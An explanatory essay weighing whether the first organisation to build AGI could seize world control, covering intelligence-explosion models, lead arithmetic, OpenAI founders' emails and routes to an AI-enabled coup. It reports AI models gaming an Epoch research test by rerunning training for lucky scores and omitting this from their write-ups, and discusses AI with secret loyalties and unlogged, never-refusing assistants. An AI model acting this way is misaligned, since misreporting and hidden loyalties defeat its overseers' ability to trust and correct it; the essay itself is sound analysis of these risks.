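# Could the first organisation to build AGI take over the world safely? The scenario and the case against monopolised access

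## The question and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some AI researchers and developers expect that the first organisation to build AGI will gain enough power to overrule everyone else. In their scenario, one developer reaches AGI before its rivals and uses it to build better AI, which soon puts the developer far ahead. It then stops the other projects by persuasion, sabotage or force (a "pivotal act"), and governs until a wider process can decide what should follow. This provisional rule is called an interim regime, and a well-meaning developer might regard it as the least bad way to keep a dangerous technology away from careless people.

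*AGI and World Government* (2026), a recent version of the argument from the research group Forethought, starts from an ordinary decision about what the AGI should be aligned to. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals that some person or body intends it to have. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say. The board then controls the AGI and whatever the AGI goes on to build. If progress after that is fast enough, the project will at some point determine what happens next for the world. It could hand power back, for instance by publishing the model or giving it to political leaders, "but that would be the project's choice". Forethought calls the details speculative and lists less extreme possibilities, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors catch up or governments coordinate. It also thinks a private company is the project least likely to end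 up ruling, because the company's own government can monitor and seize it.

In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable publicly available models. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek are some months behind, with models that anyone can download. Some of the people running these companies talk as though the decisive period has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity is a term for runaway technological acceleration.

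### From the intelligence explosion to the singleton

The technical half of the scenario is sixty years old and comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now covers any very fast progress that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. The usual word for the end product is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

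I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. People who quote him tend to leave out this condition, but a book excerpt on Bookmate includes it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied the political vocabulary. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and even a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself.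 A singleton might barely interfere with daily life. All the variants can solve global coordination problems, which is why Bostrom saw some merit in a good one. It could end arms races, for example, which independent states may be unable to do.

Bostrom's case against a singleton is that "All the eggs are in one basket." When a single state ruins its economy, its rivals may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so none of these remedies would be available. Bostrom added that it might last for ever if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenger.

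The remaining term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, reports its definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It differs from a singleton in being an ability rather than an outcome, and either can exist without the other. States that merged by treaty into a world republic would form a singleton even if none of them had ever been able to dominate the rest. An organisation with a decisive strategic advantage might also decline to take over.

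The usual example of restraint is the United States after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. It sought an international settlement, but Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that the plan collapsed once Stalin saw that the Western bloc could outvote him. No singleton formed. The American advantage may not have been decisive, however. A commenter under Grace's summary objected that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, so the destruction of a few cities might not have defeated it. Bostrom uses the case to make a point about motive. Human leaders are reluctant to risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, and he argued that an artificial system might lack many such inhibitions. If so, a superintelligence acting on its own goals would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage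 to form a singleton.

Grace also pointed out that AI could become more capable in total than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies of it. Most technologies have turned out this way. A takeover needs exclusive access, meaning that only one organisation, or a few people inside it, can use the most capable AI.

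### The OpenAI founders' emails

The founders of today's leading AI companies were privately arguing about this ten years ago. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, shared the assumption that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI, according to Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. A *Book review* on LessWrong quotes a passage in which Hassabis imagines gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. Elon Musk took a darker view of this ambition, writing in February 2016 that if DeepMind won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

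Musk's remark appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collect messages made public by his later lawsuit against OpenAI and by OpenAI's own blog posts. The messages present OpenAI as the alternative to a single winner. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that they create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Greg Brockman, another founder, gave the reasoning the next year in a draft reply to a magazine's fact-checker, writing that many agents with about the same capabilities can keep any one bad actor in check.

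The founders qualified the ideal from the beginning. Under Altman's proposal, five people, including himself and Musk, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was not obvious. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the company's leading scientist, told the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should share in the benefits, but that OpenAI need not share the science.

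By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise the billions they expected to need. OpenAI (2024), which published the correspondence in its own defence, says that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In his email of 13 September, Musk described a milder arrangement, with initial control that "will change quickly" and eventually about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. Sutskever and Brockman, still worried, wrote to him on 20 September that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he himself feared Hassabis might create one, so it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

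Two of their arguments apply well beyond Musk. He had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. They replied that as the company made real progress he would choose to keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". He had also told them that their power to resign was their greatest protection. They disagreed because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it, and a threat to leave would lose its force. They also asked Altman, among other things, why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

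The correspondence shows that people in a position to build AGI thought the danger was real enough to break up a negotiation over it, and that they did not regard a founder's good intentions as a safeguard. It does not settle whether an AGI dictatorship is possible. The court never ruled on the merits of the lawsuit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims.

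### Four claims and a comparison

"The first organisation to build AGI could take over the world safely" sounds like one prediction. It needs all of the following to be true:

1. The lead becomes decisive. A developer ahead by some number of months pulls so far away that no rival, and no state, can stop it.
2. The organisation can turn its lead into control. Technical superiority becomes authority over governments, armies and economies, even though the organisation starts out inside a country whose police can walk through its doors.
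3. The AI obeys. It pursues the goals of the people who direct it, and keeps doing so when it is much more capable than they are.
4. The organisation uses the power well and gives it back.

Experts disagree about which items on this list hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert views into three groups. In what it calls the dominance doctrine, AI takes over AI research, so even a small gap between developers keeps widening. The leader then applies its AI to weapons and production until it can easily disarm its opponents, and shuts down all other AI programmes. This assumes that the operators can keep superintelligence under their control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the speed and scale of AI progress but reject that assumption. Those who hold the replacement doctrine reject an earlier step,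 because they expect AI to do much of the work that people do now without letting one actor prevail over all others. The paper also notes that a state that "wins" may be unable to keep its own internal order stable.

Somebody who finds every one of the four claims fairly likely may still be wrong to find the conclusion likely. Give each a 70% chance, purely for illustration, and suppose that they are independent:

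0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.2401, or about 24%

The other 76% includes two kinds of failure. On the same numbers, the lead is decisive and yields control 49% of the time, but in slightly more than half of those cases the AI disobeys or the rulers abuse or keep their power. In the remaining 51%, the lead is not decisive or cannot be turned into control, and the attempt fails, which may be harmless or may mean a war.

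However, the claims are not independent, and something that makes one more likely can make another either more or less likely. A very fast intelligence explosion makes a decisive lead more likely but leaves less time to find out whether the AI obeys. Easy alignment helps with both obedience and control. Conversely, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario with its assumptions spelled out, argues that if aligning AI proved so hard that the government had to coordinate a slowdown, officials would be inside the company watching, and a chief executive would find it harder to seize power.

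An obedient AI also makes it less likely that the power will be used well. In the AI Futures Project story, the chief executive has private use of an AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He needs help from only a few submissive employees, who do not know what they are helping with, so nobody is in a position to refuse. Even if AI does not itself take over, a chief executive could use it to become dictator, and the team's guesses for the chance of this range from 2% to 20%.

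Because the claims depend on each other in this way, the 24% could be much too high or much too low. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true can be anywhere from zero, if at least one always fails, to 70%, if they are all true or all false together. A better estimate would take the claims in order and ask how likely each is given that the earlier ones have come true. We would then have to estimate how likely an organisation is to use its power well once it has beaten every rival and has an obedient superintelligence, which is a much stranger thing to estimate than how honest the same people are today.

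A low figure would not settle the matter, because even a one-in-four chance is worth taking if every alternative is worse. The fifth claim is therefore that it is safer to spread alignment knowledge (the methods, tests and findings that help a developer align an AI, not those that make it more capable) and to give many people access to the strongest models. This is a fuller form of Brockman's 2016 argument. Its two parts may deserve different verdicts. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged openness about safety measures plausibly good for both present and future generations. He was more worried about openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities. Such openness would make it less likely that a small group monopolised the benefits, but it could also make the race so close that the winner had no time for any safety method that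 caused a delay.

The comparison, like the takeover itself, depends partly on how fast AI progresses. Brockman's agents can check one another only while their capabilities stay roughly equal. If an intelligence explosion can put one agent far ahead of the others in a few weeks, wide sharing gives more people the chance to start one, including unscrupulous people with a lot of hardware. Sutskever was responding to this objection when he told his colleagues that OpenAI would have to become less open. If progress is slower, the agents have time to check one another, and the first developer's lead is also less likely to become decisive.

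## When a lead in AI becomes a decisive advantage

The three leading American AI developers are only a few months apart. In most industries, a lead that short would bring a firm some extra sales and little else. In the takeover scenario, the leader turns it into a superiority that nobody can overcome. Whether it can do so depends on how fast it improves while it is ahead.

### How months turn into capability

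Suppose that a single number can express an AI's capability, and that this number doubles every T months. A rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

Suppose, as an illustration, that the leader is three months ahead of its rival. If capability doubles once a year, the leader's AI is 1.19 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is 8 times as capable, because three months is then enough time for three doublings instead of a quarter of one.

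With a steady doubling time the ratio never changes, however long the race lasts. It grows only if the doublings come faster and faster, as they would in an intelligence explosion. A simple equation for growth that feeds on itself is

dC/dt = C²

where C is capability. An AI twice as capable then improves at twice the percentage rate, and the curve goes vertical at a definite date. In suitable units, capability at any moment is one divided by the time left until that date. If the leader has t months left, a rival L months behind has t + L, so the leader is ahead by a factor of (t + L)/t. A three-month lead gives a ratio of 1.25 when the leader has twelve months left, 4 when it has one month left and 31 when it has three days left. Real progress would run into some limit before it went vertical. Even so, a race that has looked close for years could stop being close in its last few weeks.

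The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. If AI speeds up AI research enormously, the same few months will mean a much larger gap in capability. Cotra warns that there is "a good chance" that a company with a few months' lead around when AI matches human researchers will quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

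Cotra thinks such a lead is dangerous because people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for instance to find and patch software flaws before someone else's AI exploits them. This works while the defenders' systems are about as good as the attackers'. If one company's AI were far better than the rest, no other AI could guard against it, and "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." The company could sell its AI to the police and the army, which would come to depend on it, or keep it to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra stresses that all this depends on the speed of progress. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and building AI that obeys the law rather than the company.

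### How fast the doublings might come

In the Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that speed. They simulate what happens after a developer has automated all of its AI research. At the start, 30 AIs replace each human researcher. Each AI is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the developer has 900 times as much research labour as before. Its computing power stays fixed, and only its software (algorithms, data and training methods) improves. Better software lets the developer run more and better AI researchers, who then improve the software further.

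Three quantities drive the results:

- The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress accelerates as soon as AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below, because good ideas become harder to find. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
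- The distance to the limit is how much better software can get before no further improvement is possible. They put it at 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress at recent rates.

They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of ordinary AI progress happened in less than one year, and in about 40% it happened within four months. In about 20%, more than ten years of progress happened in one year. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, from OpenAI's o3, which could reason at length before answering.

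Under the same assumptions, a three-month lead could become much larger. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled about every three months. An eightfold speed-up would cut that to 11 days. If the pace then held steady, a developer that automated its research three months before its rival would complete eight doublings, a 256-fold improvement, before its rival started automating, compared with one doubling without automation.

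A factor of 256 corresponds to only about one year of ordinary AI progress, because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing computing power, which their simulation leaves out. On the median assumption, a lead worth three months becomes a lead worth a year. With a twofold speed-up it would still be worth three months, and with a 32-fold one it would be worth four years. A one-year lead would bring great commercial success but would not obviously let an organisation disarm a nuclear state, though a four-year lead might.

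The value of r is the weakest part of the calculation. Davidson and Houlden start with a measured figure of 1.4 for image-recognition software. They raise it to 2.8 and then 4, because better training also makes models more capable and developers keep improving models after their main training. They lower it to 3 and then 1.7 because the hardware in their scenario stops growing, and finally to 1.2 because the remaining ideas will be harder to find. The result is close to 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, and the adjustments are much larger than the gap between the two. Davidson and Houlden call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers. The model also assumes that nobody pauses to understand the results or check that they are safe.

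A common objection is that computing power would limit progress, because AI researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, and 900 times the research labour would be sharing the same chips. The model partly accounts for this. In a simple version that Davidson and Houlden use as a check, 900 times the labour makes progress only 15 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds progress up 5.5 times, and having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up only 2.8 times, since they partly duplicate one another's work. But the formula assumes that extra thought can always make up for missing experiments to some degree. If it can't, the pace of experiments will limit the pace of progress.

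Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more and more of them. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that the process would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

Computing power will probably keep growing. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation behind the largest training runs has grown by about 4.5 times a year and the efficiency of training by about 3 times. With improvements made after the main training, the combined growth is more than thirtyfold a year, whereas the world's human research effort grows by less than 5%. This makes rapid acceleration more likely once AI can do the work of researchers. It doesn't explain as well why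 one developer would end up far ahead, since its rivals can buy chips too.

### Whether the rivals stay behind

Both formulas assume that the rival is a copy of the leader that started later and learns nothing from it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions a more basic assumption. It says that people who want to win the race seem to imagine a level of capability at which an AI can dominate every weaker AI, even one just a level below. There may be no such level. A developer might need to reach level 30 while its competitors were still at level 15, in which case building AGI first would not be enough to dominate them. Cotra's argument still holds, because she expects a few months to span many levels once progress is fast enough. But the objection does mean that the leader has to get far ahead and stay there, rather than just build AGI first.

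Catching up is usually easier than leading. A competitor with paid access to a model can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Sometimes even a hint is enough. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. A graph in the announcement showed how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer, and this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

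A state could also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a five-level security scale on which only the top level withstands the most determined state hackers. They place AI companies at level 2 or 3 and think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would raise them to level 4 or 5.

A rival that steals the leading model catches up immediately, but then starts to fall behind again. If software doubles every 11 days, a model stolen a month ago is behind by a factor of about six. To keep up, the rival has to keep stealing or have enough chips and skill to run its own intelligence explosion from the stolen copy.

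The leader could also become harder to copy. A commenter under the LessWrong edition of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AIs have replaced the human researchers, because no people will then know the secrets. The company could also stop distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income from selling that model, and it needs income to buy chips. Secrecy also wouldn't protect data centres from sabotage or missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a frightened state to consider. They add that a very fast intelligence explosion makes the developer more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no human group would have a decisive advantage.

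### The gaps today

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That lead equals a little over four months' progress at the trend rate. By the time Epoch published Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) about a week later, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Anthropic's model.

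OpenAI had been developing the new model all along, so it did not make up four months in a week. The gap in scores between released models therefore depends both on how far apart the developers are and on when each chooses to release. A company two months ahead would look level with its rival if it held each model back two months longer.

Developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) shows that the company ran training experiments on Astra-class models in July and August, and restricted them on 7 August after early signs of critical hacking ability. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that spending on AI per OpenAI researcher had jumped in late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders learned of this weeks later. A developer that had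 automated its research and wanted to use the advantage would have good reason to withhold its models for longer, so a tie on public benchmarks would be poor evidence that no developer was far ahead.

The leader would also have to stay ahead of more than two American competitors. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

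On these figures, the front-runner's public lead over the rest of the world is about three months, which is L in the worked example. With a doubling time of one year, that gives it a 19% edge. The lead might grow if the leading companies stopped selling access to their best models, because competitors could no longer distil them.

### How much AI research AI can do

Cotra's scenario begins when AI can match human researchers, and Davidson and Houlden's begins when AI can replace them. AI can do neither yet. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

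By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged the results. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents working unaided completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

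The 46% figure is easy to overinterpret. As an illustration, if AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.85 times as fast (1 divided by 0.54). A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit further progress. The percentage also depends on which work people choose to give the agents. If people give them harder work as they improve, it will understate the improvement.

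Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which AI models had to carry out a complete research project. Their colleagues at Epoch chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and two models that had never seen it, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked it for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

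Neither came close. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. The method also slowed training. After Epoch corrected for this and excluded gains from gaming the test, 15% remained. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

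Two newer models probably had the original paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human technique from memory, but it still fell short, so these models seem to have difficulty both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

The test covers one invention and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The misleading write-ups may matter more for the takeover scenario than the low scores. If people have to check every result, the research cannot run at machine speed, but Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that it does.

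Benchmarks suggest that AI is more capable than companies find it to be in their own work. The evaluation group METR measures the longest tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates of this kind with the companies' own figures. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths Naam derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's observed figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. When Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

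METR thinks that AI progress is continuing. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, capabilities should be improving at an increasing rate, and some observers believe they are. Anthropic's scores on the Epoch index began to climb about twice as fast in late 2025, when its coding agents were becoming useful. A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. OpenAI's scores had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason and agents were too weak to have helped. Anthropic may have made the same change later. Each company would then have accelerated once, for a reason unrelated to self-improvement, and the industry as a whole has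 not sped up twice. The data are sparse, but so far they do not show the feedback loop that the scenario requires.

### From capability to power

A large lead in AI capability does not necessarily give a lead in power. In Davidson and Houlden's simple formula for software research, 900 times the labour yields 15 times the progress, even though thinking matters more there than in almost any other field. Armies also need steel, factories and fuel. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue from the history of earlier technologies that military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the important weapons, and that AI is unlikely to bring dominance quickly. To overcome a nuclear-armed opponent, the leader would need new kinds of weapon or much better strategy.

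Sometimes, though, a small difference in capability has a large effect. If only one developer's AI can find a security flaw, the developer might use it to break into a rival's whole network, even if that AI is only slightly better than the next best.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch's experiment fits this last claim well.

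The first point is convincing for hospitals and ministries but less so for an AI company, which can reorganise itself around its own product. The median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly at the beginning of 2026 but used them every day by August. Slow institutions might even help a company that meant to overpower them if it could do so without their cooperation, though a company that needed other people's factories would have to wait for them.

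Forethought's essay considers how the leading country could come to dominate without weapons, by outgrowing the rest of the world. Economies have lately grown at roughly steady percentage rates, so countries with the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI and robots could change this, because a country could spend its output on creating more workers, who would produce more output. Forethought models this with the self-feeding equation given earlier, replacing capability with national output. In the model, the larger economy also grows at a faster rate, and eventually produces nearly everything. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

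Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would need more than half to outgrow the others. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise its share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise in the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt, since no country can make advanced chips alone. But if it reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep the same share and could still outgrow the rest.

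Forethought is fairly convinced by the objection that technology spreads. American AI would earn the most by combining with workers and machines wherever they are, for instance by showing a German factory how to build better robots, which Germany would then have. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban its companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A temporary lead might become permanent if the country used it to claim the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

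A single company would find it easier to keep its technology to itself, but it starts much smaller. It would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, perhaps by buying up most of the world's chips after automating its research. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up. Forethought puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion and generously supposes that the company has $1 trillion of it and nine months to spare. The company's factories and robots would have to double every month:

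$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Forethought's own estimate for the period just after AGI is one doubling a year. At that rate the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. In a later note, Forethought says faster doubling is more plausible because the company would be using the much stronger AI that exists at the end of a software intelligence explosion. Forethought still considers the outcome unlikely, partly because a government would have to let a private firm build more industry than the rest of the world combined.

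## How a company could turn its AI into political control, and what could stop it

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to enforce the rules and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, cite this case as an example of how officials can limit a leader's power. They add that soldiers often refuse to join coups, and that even dictators have to win over groups such as the army. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

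An AI workforce could make such refusals irrelevant. By 2030, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues use, the largest AI company may have enough chips for 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of what a human brain does run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used its computing power as efficiently as a brain, the number of copies the company could run would lie between these two figures:

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million

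10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas an American worker averages about 1,800. The copies would therefore do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. About 20 million people worldwide work full time in research and development. The estimate is so wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible. They also accept that robots need a lot of technical progress to match people at physical work.

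Ordinary citizens have some influence because the state needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have reliably served human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens are often less accountable, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be less accountable too. The paper describes a slow loss of influence that nobody plans, but this loss would also help someone who did plan to seize power, because strikes do little harm to a ruler whose workers are machines.

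### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues see three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace their staff with AI that is openly loyal to them. Someone could give an AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated rules. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking. The first two are dangerous mainly once governments and armies widely use the loyal AI, but exclusive access is dangerous even if they don't.

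Open loyalty could come about without any plot. In one of the report's examples, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical requests, but managers argue that this would slow the work, so the AI obeys any legal instruction. In another example, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The robots obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled what they should do when the two conflict.

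A good rule for when military robots should obey orders is hard to write. If they always obey their commander, they will help with a coup when ordered to. If they judge for themselves which orders are lawful, they might refuse a legitimate order in a war, or a commander with a clever legal argument might talk them into following an illegitimate one. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves the law to its human operators, but that won't work once robots replace the operators.

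Secret loyalties were hard to create when Davidson and colleagues wrote their report in April 2025. Developers could train an AI to deceive users about its intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Doing this to a prominent model would also have taken a lot of technical work, which other staff would probably have noticed. Both protections weaken once AI does the AI research. Few people would then be watching, and one generation of AI could pass a secret loyalty on to the next, until governments and armies were using AI with that loyalty.

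Detection will also improve, and it may keep up. Auditors could search an AI's training data, test its behaviour in many situations and study its inner workings. But if one company is far ahead, the auditors will be using weaker AI than the company does, so its lead would protect it from inspection as well as competition. If several companies are about level, outsiders have the expertise to check each one.

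Exclusive access can begin with ordinary delays before a release, or with sensible safety measures such as OpenAI's restriction of its Astra-class models in August. Davidson and colleagues worry that such restrictions will not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use of the best models to be more productive. Once AI can do the research, the researchers will not need access either. A few executives could then control much stronger AI than outsiders know about.

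Each of the three dangers makes the others worse. A person with sole use of a strong research AI can create secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. A secretly loyal AI gives its master a further advantage by doing worse work for everyone else.

### Three routes to power

A company's leader could use these advantages to build an armed force, take over the state from inside, or form an alliance with the head of government.

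A small group can overthrow a government. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. A company could not normally raise even a small army, because doing so takes many people and a long time, and somebody would report it. But with capable AI and robots, the company could design and manufacture weapons without employing anybody who might talk.

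Davidson and colleagues nevertheless consider a secret weapons programme risky and rather implausible for a chief executive. They think the company would more likely build a huge civilian industry and convert it to making weapons only when the government tried to break the company up. Antitrust cases can take years, and American law allows monopolies that do not behave anti-competitively.

The company would struggle to grow large enough. No company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. At one doubling a year, the rate Forethought expects just after AGI, the company's home government would have several years to notice. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people in AI safety suggest. Steckler is writing about rogue AI, but a company that challenged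 the US military would face the same opponent.

The company could avoid this fight if the government came to depend on its AI. Cotra says that if a state's police and army relied on AI loyal to one chief executive, it would be like a government staffed entirely by foreign double agents. Rose Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, says that an extreme concentration of power might happen without a coup or a dramatic end to democracy. She points out that checks and balances developed over centuries among people working at human speed, and doubts that they will automatically work on a vast AI workforce.

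An alliance with a president or prime minister would combine the company's AI with the legal authority of someone who already commands the army and does not have to overcome the government. Governments rarely use many of their powers to the full because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and take far more opponents to court. Each partner would have reason to fear the other, because whoever ultimately controlled the AI could replace even close allies with it.

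The alliance might not be voluntary. A commenter under Cotra's essay thinks the state is much more likely to nationalise a company, at least in part, than to be overpowered by it. The executive branch would then help decide the AI's goals and when the company may release it.

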